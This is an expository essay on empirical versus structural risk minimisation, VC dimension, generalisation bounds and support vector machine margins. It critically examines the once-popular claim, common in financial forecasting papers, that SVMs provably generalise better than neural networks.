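# Structural and empirical risk minimisation: why support vector machines were argued to generalise better than neural networks

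## Learning from examples, and the argument in five steps

A support vector machine (SVM) is a method that uses past cases with known answers to produce a rule for predicting new ones, such as whether a handwritten mark is a 3 or an 8, or whether a stock index will close higher tomorrow. Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed it in the first half of the 1990s, when engineers were already using neural networks for the same tasks. Through the 1990s and 2000s, many researchers argued that SVMs would predict new data better than neural networks, and that one could know this before running any experiment. Training a network, they said, only lowers its error on the data in hand, while training an SVM lowers a mathematical upper limit on its expected error on new data. Forecasters of financial prices adopted the argument early because price data are noisy and a flexible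 method can fit noise very well.

### Training error and expected risk

*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) describes learning with three components. A generator draws inputs x at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. A supervisor assigns an output y to each input, by a rule that may be partly random. The learning machine is a set of functions, from which training selects one. In a stock-index problem, x might be a dozen indicators computed from recent prices, and y the direction of the next day's move.

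The only information available is a sample of ℓ independent draws (x, y) from that one distribution. Such draws are called "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed. Independence means one draw carries no information about the next. Identical distribution means the source does not change during training or between training and use. A shuffled stack of scanned digits comes close to meeting both conditions, but a series of daily prices clearly fits them less well.

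A loss function L(y, f(x)) scores a single prediction. In a two-class problem the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and for numerical forecasts it is often the squared difference. Averaging the loss in two ways gives the two quantities on which everything else turns:

Expected risk: R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]

Training error: R_emp(f) = (1/ℓ) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Expected risk is the average loss over the whole distribution. With the 0–1 loss, it is the probability of misclassifying a new case, which a forecaster cares about but cannot compute. Training error, also called empirical risk, is the average loss over the sample and is easy to compute. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a fixed set of functions, the one with the lowest training error. ERM applies to much more than neural networks. Vapnik counts least squares and maximum likelihood, both standard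 methods in classical statistics, as instances of it.

If a function is fixed beforehand, training error can safely stand in for expected risk, because the law of large numbers brings the two close together given enough examples. Training, however, selects a function because its training error is low. If a market's daily direction is a fair coin toss and a million trading rules guess it at random, each rule has about a one-in-a-million chance of calling 20 days in a row correctly (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so about one of them will have a perfect record. That rule's training error is zero, but its expected risk is one half, the same as every other rule's.

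A function overfits when it closely fits accidents of the sample that new data do not repeat. The danger grows with capacity, meaning how many different labellings of the data a set of functions can fit. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, compares a machine with too much capacity to a botanist with a photographic memory, who decides that a new tree is not a tree because it has a different number of leaves from any she has seen. A machine with too little capacity is like her lazy brother, who calls anything green a tree. The usual measure of capacity in this literature is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that a set of functions can label in every possible way, which is three for straight lines in a plane.

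Practitioners get around the problem by estimating expected risk on a hold-out set, which is data kept out of training. Most machine learning relies on such splits rather than formal guarantees, according to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the gap between hold-out error and expected risk as of the order of 1/√n, for n fresh examples and a bounded loss. Hold-out estimates are not very precise for markets. Over 600 independent trading days, a forecaster with no skill has an expected hit ratio of 50% with a standard error of about two percentage points, so a score of 53% is weak evidence of skill.

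The estimate is also reliable only if the hold-out set plays no part in choosing the predictor. Someone who tries thirty settings and reports the best hold-out score repeats the mistake of the million trading rules on a smaller scale. The usual remedy is to compare settings on a separate validation set and leave the hold-out set untouched until the end. Tay and Cao (2002), in *Modified support vector machines in financial time series forecasting*, split their futures data chronologically into training, validation and test sets. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* remarks that there would hardly be any need for hold-out data if theory supplied a guarantee that one could act on. Vapnik's theory was attractive because it seemed to supply such a guarantee.

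### The two rivals

A back-propagation network has layers of units, with inputs at one end, an output at the other and one or more "hidden" layers between. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a smooth S-shaped function, the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid is smooth, its slope can be used to work out which way to adjust the weights. Earlier designs used units with a hard yes-or-no threshold, whose slope is either zero or undefined and so can't be used this way. In the 1960s Frank Rosenblatt settled for adjusting only the weights into the output unit. The back-propagation algorithm of 1986 made it possible to adjust all of them (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995, *Support-Vector Networks*).

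The algorithm computes how the training error would change with a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − γ ∇R_emp(w)

Here γ is the step size, and the computer repeats the step many thousands of times. The procedure ends in a local minimum, a point lower than those around it but perhaps not the lowest of all. Which minimum it reaches depends on where it started. Vapnik adds in his 1999 overview that the descent can be slow and that the steepness of the sigmoid needs tuning, so a good result depends on "the art of the researcher". The user must also choose the number of hidden units, the step size and when to stop.

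If a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can separate two classes of points, usually many such surfaces can. An SVM chooses the one with the widest empty band between the classes, and the width of that band is the margin. If the surface has the equation w·x + b = 0, with w and b scaled so that the nearest points on either side give the values +1 and −1, the margin is 2/‖w‖, so maximising the margin is the same as minimising ‖w‖. The points on the edges of the band are the support vectors, and training on them alone would give the same surface.

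Real classes overlap, and Cortes and Vapnik dealt with this by letting points stray into the band or across it, at a price. In its common form, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

where ξᵢ measures how far point i falls short of its own edge of the band, and C, which the user sets, is the price of straying. For numerical forecasts the penalty on the weights stays and the loss changes: errors smaller than a tolerance ε cost nothing.

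Flat surfaces are too rigid for most problems, so the method first maps the data into a larger feature space. For instance, two inputs (x₁, x₂) become three features (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), and a plane in feature space corresponds to a curve in input space. A polynomial of degree four or five in 200 inputs can need a billion features, but training and prediction use the data only through inner products. In the two-input example, the inner product of the mapped versions of x and z is exactly (x·z)², which a computer can evaluate without constructing the features. A function that computes this inner product directly from the inputs is called a kernel.

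Once the user has fixed C and the kernel, the quantity to minimise is convex, or bowl-shaped, so every local solution is also a global one, as Burges notes. Two people who train an SVM on the same data with the same settings will therefore get the same minimum, while two people who train a neural network from different starting weights will very often get different ones.

### The argument

Written out in full, with the steps that its users often skipped, the argument runs as follows.

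1. Low training error does not ensure low expected risk when data are few relative to capacity. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, told neural-network researchers in 1991 that in this case even zero training error guarantees nothing. His later rule of thumb was that a sample is small if it has fewer than 20 examples per unit of VC dimension.

2. Training error plus a capacity term bounds expected risk from above, with high probability. The capacity term rises with VC dimension and falls as examples accumulate. The bound covers every function in the set at once, including whichever one training selects, and so it survives the selection problem that defeats the law of large numbers.

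3. An SVM minimises that bound. Choosing both the set of functions and the function in it, so that training error plus the capacity term is lowest, is structural risk minimisation (SRM). SVMs "were constructed to minimize" the bound, wrote Vapnik, in *Universal Learning Technology*, in 2005: the price C governs the training errors, and the margin governs capacity.

4. Neural networks minimise training error alone. Gunn (1998), in *Support Vector Machines for Classification and Regression*, states this flatly of "conventional neural networks". Vapnik was more careful in 1999. On his account the designer of a network fixes its capacity by choosing the architecture, and training then lowers the remaining term.

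5. A lower bound means better predictions in practice, above all on noisy data such as prices.

Therefore SVMs generalise better than neural networks.

These claims are of different kinds. The statements about training error and the bound are mathematical and hold wherever the i.i.d. condition holds. The claim that an SVM minimises the bound concerns one algorithm, and the claim that networks minimised only their training error concerns how people used them in the 1990s. The last premise most needs evidence, because it does not follow from the rest. A bound only limits how high the expected risk can be. If the bounds for two predictors are 0.30 and 0.60, their expected risks could still be 0.25 and 0.10, and the predictor with the higher bound would be much better. Burges, who thought well of SVMs, conceded this in his tutorial. He used the bound as a guide and wrote that no existing theory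 guaranteed an SVM's accuracy on a given problem.

Vapnik was the main author of the argument. Its underlying theory dates from the late 1960s, and the maximum-margin plane from 1965. He presented the contrast between ERM and SRM to the neural-network community in 1991. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik combined the plane with kernels in 1992, and Cortes and Vapnik extended the method to overlapping classes in 1995. Burges's tutorial and Gunn's technical report brought the argument to more readers in 1998. Gunn called SRM superior to ERM, based on a 1997 study by his own group. Finance researchers took up the argument between 2001 and 2003. Wang (2014), in *Stock price direction prediction by directly using prices data*, still gave SRM as the reason why SVMs often overfit less than networks, citing Cortes and Vapnik as the authority and an earlier stock-index experiment as support.

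In the finance papers, the five steps take up only two or three sentences. Cao and Tay (2001), in *Financial Forecasting Using Support Vector Machines*, complain that networks capture "unwanted noise" along with the useful information in their data. They then say that SVMs minimise an upper bound on the generalisation error, whereas most older methods minimise training error, and add, "This will result in better generalisation than conventional techniques." The word "will" is their only statement of the fifth premise. Kim (2003), in *Financial time series forecasting using support vector machines*, draws the same contrast between ERM and SRM. He adds that an SVM's solution may be a global optimum while networks tend to fall into local ones, and concludes that overfitting is "unlikely to occur with SVM".

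### The separate claim about local minima

Kim's conclusion rests on two largely unrelated claims. The capacity argument concerns which quantity training should minimise, while the claim about local minima concerns whether training reaches the minimum of whatever quantity is chosen. Other authors kept the two apart. Tay and Cao list the unique solution as "another merit" of SVMs, after the bound, and Cao and Tay mention local minima under the heading of training speed.

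A network stuck in a poor local minimum has a higher training error than it could have had. This is a failure to fit the training data, which is nearly the opposite of overfitting. A perfect optimiser would lower the network's training error, but by the first premise its expected risk may rise or fall. Having a single optimum doesn't prevent overfitting either. Least-squares regression with as many independent coefficients as observations has exactly one solution, and it reproduces all the noise in the sample. Kim himself warns, a few pages after the passage above, that a bad choice of C and of the kernel's width can cause an SVM to overfit, even though the training problem is just as convex at the bad settings as at the good ones.

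Freedom from local minima is still useful because it makes results repeatable, and a network that stops at a poor minimum may well predict badly. But the two explanations for an SVM's success imply different experimental results. If SVMs do better because they control capacity, the network should fit the training data well but show a larger gap between training error and hold-out error. If they do better because networks get stuck in local minima, the network should already do worse than the SVM on the training data.

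## Empirical and structural risk minimisation

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) uses training error as an estimate of expected risk. This introduces little error when data are plentiful and the set of functions, F, is not too rich. Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is meant for when data are scarce, and it makes the choice of F part of the problem.

### When the lowest training error is good enough

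Vapnik (2000), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, calls ERM consistent for a given set of functions F and a given distribution if, as the sample grows, the expected risk and the training error of the function it picks both converge to the lowest expected risk available in F. Given enough data, a consistent method therefore picks nearly the best function in F, and the training error is a fair estimate of that function's expected risk. The function may still be a poor one. If F contains only straight lines and the true boundary is a circle, ERM can do no better than the best line.

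ERM can also fail on an easy problem, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf showed in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). They draw x at random between 0 and 1 and label it −1 if it is below 0.5 and +1 otherwise. Their classifier memorises the training points and predicts +1 everywhere else. Its training error is zero, so ERM over the set of all functions may well return it. It is wrong on half of all new cases, however much training data it has.

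The law of large numbers doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each function separately. At every sample size, some functions in a very rich set will still look much better than they are. Uniform convergence rules this out by requiring the largest gap in the set, sup |R(f) − R_emp(f)|, to shrink to zero in probability as ℓ grows.

It is easy to see that uniform convergence is sufficient. Let f_ℓ be the function that ERM picks and f* the one with the lowest expected risk in F. The excess risk of f_ℓ splits into three parts:

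R(f_ℓ) − R(f*) = [R(f_ℓ) − R_emp(f_ℓ)] + [R_emp(f_ℓ) − R_emp(f*)] + [R_emp(f*) − R(f*)]

The middle part is zero or negative, because f_ℓ has the lowest training error. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap in the set. So the expected error of f_ℓ, the function ERM picks, exceeds the lowest in the set by at most twice the largest gap, and this excess goes to zero if the largest gap does.

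Whether uniform convergence is also necessary remained open from 1968 to 1989. One obstacle was a trivial exception. Take any set of functions without uniform convergence and add one function whose loss is lower than that of all the others on every possible example. ERM will always pick the added function, so it is consistent even though uniform convergence still fails. Vapnik excludes such cases with a stricter definition of consistency. For any level c, after all functions with an expected risk of c or less are removed, the lowest training error among the remaining functions must still converge to their lowest expected risk.

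Under that definition, necessity follows from a short argument. Suppose that at every sample size there is a fair chance that some function has a training error at least ε below its expected risk. Divide the range of possible risks into finitely many bands of width ε/2. At least one band must continue to contain such functions, with a fair chance, as the sample grows. Let c be the bottom of that band, and remove every function whose expected risk is below c. The lowest expected risk among the remaining functions is at least c, but there is a fair chance that their lowest training error is below c − ε/2. The two minima do not converge to the same value, so ERM is not consistent. Because ERM picks functions for their low training error, only functions whose training error is too far below their expected risk matter here. The exact condition, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1989, is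 therefore one-sided and requires only that the largest value of R(f) − R_emp(f) go to zero.

Vapnik concluded that any analysis of ERM has to be a worst-case analysis. This is right for ERM as defined, because ERM does not specify which function to choose among those with equal training error. It does not necessarily hold for an algorithm that consistently selects certain functions from among them.

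### Shattering and the VC dimension

Uniform convergence holds for any finite set of functions. Most useful sets are infinite, but many of their functions label a given sample identically. For example, moving a line slightly usually leaves every data point on the same side. Uniform convergence therefore depends on how many different labellings of the data the set can produce.

A set of functions shatters a group of r points if it can label them in all 2^r possible ways. The VC dimension, h, is the size of the largest group the set can shatter.

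Straight lines in a plane can shatter the three corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side, which covers all eight labellings. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If the points form a four-sided figure, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three. Lines need to shatter only one set of three points for this to hold, so it doesn't matter that they cannot separate the middle of three points in a row from the other two.

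Hyperplanes, the counterpart of lines in n dimensions, have a VC dimension of n + 1. Burges proves this by taking one of the points as the origin. Hyperplanes can shatter the set of points exactly when the vectors from that origin to the other points are linearly independent, and n-dimensional space can contain at most n linearly independent vectors. A linear rule based on 12 price indicators therefore has a VC dimension of 13.

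A hyperplane in n dimensions also has n + 1 adjustable numbers, n weights and a threshold, so it is tempting to think that capacity is just a count of parameters. A counterexample that Burges credits to E. Levin and J. S. Denker has a single parameter α:

f(x) = +1 if sin(αx) > 0, and −1 otherwise

If the points are at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, α = 1011π gives the first three the labels −1, +1, −1. The values of αx are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative. The digits of 1011 encode the labels, and the same construction works for any labels and any number of points, so the VC dimension is infinite. Even so, this family cannot shatter the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, because no value of α gives them the labels +1, +1, −1, +1.

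For two-class problems, ERM is consistent under every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents this equivalence as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory. Vapnik connects the infinite case with Karl Popper's view that a theory which no observation could contradict is not scientific. If a set of functions can produce every labelling of nearly every sample, a training error of zero is practically guaranteed whatever the labels are, so it provides no evidence. With a finite VC dimension and a large enough sample, a low training error is informative because it is not guaranteed.

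### The bound

Consistency is about infinitely many examples. For a finite number, and with the 0–1 loss, Burges gives the bound in the following form. With probability at least 1 − η, every function in the set satisfies

R ≤ R_emp + √[ (h(ln(2ℓ/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / ℓ ]

The square root is the capacity term. It depends on the VC dimension h, the number of examples ℓ and the permitted failure rate η, but not on the particular function or the distribution. The probability is over random draws of the sample. If η is 0.05, the inequality fails for at least one function in the set in at most one sample in twenty. Lowering η has little effect on the capacity term. With 10,000 examples and h = 100, going from η = 0.05 to one in a million raises it only from 0.252 to 0.254. Increasing h has a much larger effect, because h multiplies the largest part of the expression.

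The proof starts with a single function chosen before the data arrive. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of its training error differing from its expected risk by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2ℓε²). For m functions, the probability that at least one differs by that much is at most m times this bound. This step, the union bound, explains what happened to the million coin-tossing trading rules used earlier to introduce overfitting. Over 10,000 independent days, with 95% confidence, all million training errors would lie within 0.030 of the expected risks, compared with 0.014 for a single rule. Over 20 days the margin for the million rules is 0.66, which is wide enough for a worthless rule to have a perfect record.

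For an infinite set, multiplying by the number of functions gives infinity. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, avoided this by imagining a second sample of the same size, which later writers call a ghost sample. A function's error on the ghost sample is likely to be near its expected risk, so if its training error is far from its expected risk, its training error is probably far from its ghost error too. A gap of ε between training error and expected risk is therefore at most twice as probable as a gap of ε/2 between the errors on the two samples, as long as ℓ is at least 2/ε². With the ghost error in place of the expected risk, only 2ℓ points matter, and even an infinite set of functions can label them in at most 2^(2ℓ) ways.

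The next step is to shuffle the 2ℓ points at random between the two halves. For any one labelling, it is unlikely that the errors will fall mostly in one half, and the probability of a gap of ε/2 is at most 2exp(−ε²ℓ/8). Let G(2ℓ) be the largest number of labellings that the set can produce on 2ℓ points, which the authors call the growth function. Multiplying everything together gives

P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 4 G(2ℓ) exp(−ε²ℓ/8)

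If the set can produce all 2^(2ℓ) labellings, the growth function rises faster than the exponential falls, and the inequality is useless. If G grows only like a power of ℓ, the exponential falls faster than G grows, and the right-hand side tends to zero. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that G(r) either equals 2^r for every r or stays below a fixed power of r. If the VC dimension is h, G(r) is at most (er/h)^h once r reaches h, where e is about 2.718. Substituting this bound into the inequality, setting the right-hand side equal to η and solving for ε gives a capacity term of the form above. Vapnik raised the constant in the exponent from 1/8 to 1/4 in 1979, and by 1991 there was a proof with a constant of 1, which Burges's version uses. The original constant of 1/8 makes the capacity term √8, or about 2.8, times as large as a constant of 1 does.

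Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted these results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968 in a three-page note, without a proof of the result on labellings. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) points out that the note already presents the uniform law of large numbers as something "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms", though it does not yet make the VC dimension explicit. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published the result on labellings in 1972, and Sauer's version was tighter than the 1971 version.

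### Choosing the set as well as the function

When examples are plentiful relative to h, the capacity term is small and minimising the training error alone is sensible. When they are not, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974 to minimise both parts of the bound. Training error belongs to one function and the capacity term to a whole set, so SRM needs a range of sets to choose from. The user arranges the functions in nested sets,

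S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⊂ S₃ ⊂ …, with VC dimensions h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ h₃ ≤ …

and then proceeds in two steps. The first is ordinary ERM inside each set, which yields one candidate per set. The second is to add each candidate's training error to the capacity term of its set and keep the candidate with the lowest sum. Polynomials are a simple case. If S₁ holds the rules that classify x by the sign of a straight-line function, S₂ those that use a quadratic, and so on, each extra degree lowers the minimum training error or leaves it unchanged, and raises the VC dimension by one.

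Suppose there are 10,000 examples, η is 0.05, and three nested sets have VC dimensions of 10, 100 and 1,000. The best functions in these sets have training errors of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 respectively. The last two columns repeat the calculation for smaller and larger samples, using the same training errors for simplicity, although these would change with the sample.

| VC dimension | Training error | Capacity term (10,000 examples) | Bound (10,000) | Bound (1,000) | Bound (1,000,000) |
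|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 0.11 |

ERM over the largest set selects the function with a training error of 0.02, whatever the sample size. With 10,000 examples, SRM selects the middle set, because the largest set would lower the training error by eight points but raise the capacity term by 38. With 1,000 examples, SRM selects the smallest set. With a million, it selects the largest set, as ERM does, so the two principles differ only when data are scarce relative to capacity.

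Within a single set of functions, ERM and SRM choose the same function. The capacity term is the same for every function in the set, so the function with the lowest training error also has the lowest bound. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* describes ERM as selecting the hypothesis with the sharpest uniform upper bound on its true risk. The finance papers' claim that SVMs minimise an upper bound while older methods minimise training error is therefore misleading as stated, because minimising training error over a fixed set also minimises an upper bound. SRM differs only in comparing sets of different capacity.

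The user has to fix the nested sets before seeing the data, because the bound holds for a set chosen in advance. Drawing the sets around functions that happen to fit the data would bring back the selection problem that the bound was designed to solve. Comparing several sets also lowers the overall confidence, since each of the three bounds in the table may fail with probability 0.05. Dividing η by three would keep the total failure probability at 0.05 and change the capacity terms by less than 0.01.

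SRM also has a long-run guarantee that ERM over a fixed set cannot match. A fixed set of finite VC dimension may contain no good function, and ERM may fail on a set of infinite VC dimension. Nested sets let the capacity grow with the sample. Vapnik shows that the expected risk then converges to the lowest value in the whole family, provided the nested sets together can approximate any function in it and capacity grows slowly enough. For losses with a fixed upper limit, slowly enough means that h·ln(ℓ)/ℓ goes to zero. The best rate of growth depends on how quickly the best available function improves as the sets get larger. If the lowest attainable risk approaches its limit like 1/h, the best h grows roughly as the cube root of ℓ, so it takes about eight times as much data to justify twice the capacity.

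### What a lower bound is worth

With 10,000 examples SRM selects the middle set, but the function that ERM selects from the largest set could still have the lower expected risk, because the bound is only an upper limit. How likely this is depends on how loose the bound is. Burges tried to violate the bound with a machine designed to generalise as badly as possible, a "notebook" that stores the labels of m training examples. It gives the same answer for every other case, and is right half the time because the two classes are equally common. Its VC dimension is m. With 10,000 examples and m = 1,000, its training error is 0.45 and its expected risk is 0.50. The gap of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the 0.63 that the capacity term allows.

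With η = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the capacity term passes 1 once h/ℓ exceeds about 0.37, and the bound is then empty because an error rate cannot be higher than 1. The term passes one half, the error rate of a coin toss, at an h/ℓ of about 0.054, or roughly 19 examples per unit of VC dimension, which is close to Vapnik's threshold of 20 for a small sample. For small samples, where he recommends SRM, the bound therefore guarantees little or no improvement on coin tossing, even for a function with no training errors. Reducing the capacity term to 0.05 takes about 4,000 examples per unit of VC dimension.

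A second bound in Vapnik's book is tighter when training error is low. If the training error is zero, the capacity term becomes four times the square of the one above, so for h = 10 it is 0.036 instead of 0.095. But the second bound is looser wherever the original term is above a quarter, as Burges notes, so it does not help with the larger sets.

The bounds are loose on ordinary problems mostly because they must also cover the worst distributions, not because the proofs are careless. For some distributions the largest gap is of about the order that the bound allows, and Vapnik writes that his bounds cannot be improved significantly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf regard this generality as both a strength and a weakness. The weakness is that a capacity measure that ignores the distribution cannot give a tighter bound when the distribution is favourable. They recommend Rademacher complexity, which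 measures how well the functions in a set can match labels assigned by coin toss to points drawn from the actual distribution, and which usually gives much sharper bounds.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers make it harder to infer error from capacity. They give a new point the class of the closest training point. They can reproduce any labelling of any number of distinct points, so their training error is zero and their VC dimension is infinite. Burges observes that the bound is then invalid, not just uninformative, because the uniform convergence it depends on fails. He also observes that these classifiers can still perform well.

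In the toy problem with the boundary at 0.5, the memorising classifier errs on half of new cases. The nearest-neighbour rule errs only between 0.5 and the midpoint of the two training points closest to 0.5 on either side. With 100 training points, that interval is about 0.005 wide on average, so the error rate is about half a percent. Both rules have zero training error and come from sets of infinite VC dimension. They differ only in how they classify cases between the training points, which neither term of the bound measures.

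Noisy labels hurt the nearest-neighbour rule because it copies every mislabelled point. The usual remedy is to take a vote among the k nearest points. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the expected risk of this rule converges to the lowest that any rule could achieve, whatever the distribution, if k grows with the sample size ℓ while k/ℓ goes to zero. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf interpret k as controlling the size of the set of functions, with a large k corresponding to a small set. On this interpretation, the rule also controls capacity, but in a way that the VC dimension of a fixed set does not describe.

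Burges anticipated the complaint that the bound is loose and conceded that this gives critics "a justifiable target", but he argued that a bound may be far too high and still rank machines correctly. If every bound exceeds the expected risk by roughly the same amount, the machine with the lowest bound will also have the lowest risk. He had some evidence for this from handwritten digits, where the bound was about a hundred times the measured error but both were lowest at the same kernel width.

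This is the best defence of SRM as a practical guide, and it is convincing for some comparisons. When machines differ only in one setting, such as the degree of a polynomial or the width of a kernel, the slack may well vary little from one to the next. There is much less reason to expect this when comparing an SVM with a neural network. The slack depends on how the data suit each set of functions and on which function the algorithm tends to pick, and both can differ widely between the two. The claim that SVMs generalise better than networks requires the slack to be similar across methods, which nothing in the theory implies. Burges's own conclusion about loose bounds was that "we must rely on experiment to be the judge".

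### Cross-validation and penalised fitting

Cross-validation, like SRM, is a way to choose which set of functions to use, but it needs no capacity term. The user divides the data into, say, five parts. For each set of functions, the user trains on four parts, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. The user then chooses the set with the lowest average error. The method works for nearest neighbours as well as for polynomials because it does not require knowing the VC dimension.

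Validation is also more precise. Take the three candidates from the worked example, and suppose the user trains them on 8,000 examples and keeps 2,000 as a single validation set. Training did not use those 2,000 examples, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply. With 95% confidence, all three validation errors lie within 0.035 of the expected risks, whereas the capacity terms for the same three sets ranged from 0.10 to 0.63. This guarantee rests on the same assumption of independent draws from one distribution, and it needs no theory of capacity. However, it leaves 2,000 fewer examples for training, which matters when data are scarce. It also weakens as the user tries more candidates, though slowly, with the margin reaching 0.051 for a thousand candidates.

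Penalised fitting, or regularisation, replaces the nested sets with a single objective:

R_emp(f) + γ Ω(f)

Here Ω measures the size or roughness of the function, for instance the squared length of its weight vector, and γ sets how heavily Ω is penalised. This approach is closely related to SRM. Vapnik pointed out in 1991 that sets of functions with increasing limits on the length of the weight vector form a nested structure, and that for a convex loss, minimising the training error within one of these sets amounts to minimising the penalised objective for a suitable γ. Changing γ therefore moves between the nested sets.

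SRM adds a stopping rule, which selects the set with the lowest sum of training error and capacity term. In penalised fitting, the penalty weight γ is free, and users generally set it by validation. This approach has the structure of SRM without its stopping rule. Its success is therefore little evidence for the bound, which was not used to choose γ. As an example of SVM practice, Tay and Cao used a separate validation set for their futures data.

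SRM does not determine the structure itself either. According to Vapnik's later lecture slides, *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, the questions that a complete theory would have to answer include how to select the admissible functions and how to build a structure on them. Capacity is a property of a set of functions, not of a single function, so the same polynomial could belong to the first set of one structure and the fiftieth set of another, with very different bounds. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf conclude that whether a problem is hard to learn depends on finding a suitable set of functions, and thus on prior knowledge of the problem. Even a very complicated target is easy to learn if the set contains it and little else. For linear classifiers, Vapnik favoured a structure that orders the functions by their margin.

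## How a support vector machine limits capacity, and what was proved about it

The third premise, that an SVM minimises the bound, depends on ordering linear classifiers by their margin. The idea is that a wide margin implies a low VC dimension, however many features the classifier uses. An SVM that widens the margin while keeping training errors low would then lower both parts of the bound. In the 1990s this idea was well motivated, but its proof had a gap. Later work closed most of the gap with different bounds, which also apply to methods other than SVMs.

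### The training problem

With w and b scaled so that the nearest points of the two classes give +1 and −1, every training point satisfies

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1

The distance from a point x to the plane is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. The nearest points on each side have |w·x + b| = 1, so they are 1/‖w‖ away and the margin is 2/‖w‖. Burges gives the example of a positive point at 1 and a negative point at 2 on a line. The solution is w = −2 and b = 3, which gives +1 at the first point and −1 at the second. The margin is 2/2 = 1, which is the distance between the two points.

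When the classes overlap, no plane meets all these conditions, and the objective ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ lets each point fall short of 1 by its slack ξᵢ. A point on the wrong side of the plane has a slack above 1, so the total slack is at least the number of training errors. It can be much larger, since one point with a slack of 6 adds as much to the total as four errors with a slack of 1.5 each. The SVM thus minimises a convex substitute for the training error in the bound. Evgeniou, Pontil and Poggio (2000) point out in *Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* that counting the errors themselves would make the problem computationally intractable.

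The standard way to solve the problem attaches a multiplier αᵢ to each training point and finds the multipliers that maximise

Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0

where K is the kernel. The prediction for a new point x is the sign of Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b. Points beyond the edges of the band have αᵢ = 0 and drop out of the sum, and those that remain are the support vectors. C caps the influence that any one point can have on the surface, which matters when some labels are wrong.

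Cao and Tay forecast futures prices with the regression version. Its loss is ε-insensitive:

|y − f(x)|_ε = max(0, |y − f(x)| − ε)

If ε is half a percentage point, a forecast that misses the return by 0.3 points receives no penalty, and one that misses by 0.8 points receives a penalty of 0.3. Training minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of these penalties. Points closer than ε to the function have no effect on the solution, so the support vectors are the points at a distance of ε or more. A small ‖w‖ makes the function flat, because moving a distance δ in feature space changes the forecast by at most ‖w‖δ. It does not widen a band between classes, because regression has no classes.

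Evgeniou and colleagues write both the classification and regression versions as the average loss plus λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in feature space. Only the loss differs. They also cite a proof that any classification SVM has the same solution, up to a constant factor, as some regression SVM trained with the labels +1 and −1 as targets.

### Why a wide margin should limit capacity

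Kernels make the number of features enormous. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, the polynomial kernel (x·z)⁴ corresponds to a feature space of 183,181,376 dimensions. The VC dimension of planes in that space is one higher, so the capacity term in the bound would exceed 1 unless the sample contained nearly 500 million images.

Vapnik's answer was that planes with a wide margin are a much smaller set. If the data lie in a ball of diameter D in a d-dimensional feature space, and the margin is at least M, the VC dimension satisfies

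h ≤ min(D²/M², d) + 1

with D²/M² rounded up to a whole number. For D = 2 and M = 0.5, D²/M² is 16. The VC dimension is at most 17, whether the space has twenty dimensions or infinitely many. (In the plane the limit is still three, because d is smaller than 16.) With h = 17, the capacity term is 0.12 for 10,000 examples and 0.32 for 1,000.

For planes through the centre of the ball, a short argument shows why the bound does not depend on the number of features. Suppose such planes can separate r points in every possible way, always keeping each point at least M/2 from the plane. For a given labelling, let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the separating plane. Each yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least M/2, so their sum w·Σyᵢxᵢ is at least rM/2, and the vector Σyᵢxᵢ must be at least that long. This holds for every labelling, so the average squared length of Σyᵢxᵢ over all labellings is at least r²(M/2)².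 But the cross terms cancel in that average, leaving Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most r(D/2)² because every point lies within D/2 of the centre. So r²(M/2)² is at most r(D/2)², and r is at most D²/M².

Burges reaches the general result differently, by assuming that the points hardest to rule out lie on the surface of the ball, equally far apart. In a plane with D = 2, three such points form an equilateral triangle, and a band of width 1.5 can separate any one of them from the other two. A margin of up to 1.5 therefore allows three points to be shattered, a margin between 1.5 and 2 allows two, and a wider margin allows one. Vapnik held that symmetry justifies the assumption in every dimension, but Burges wrote in 1998 that it needed a rigorous proof and that he knew of none.

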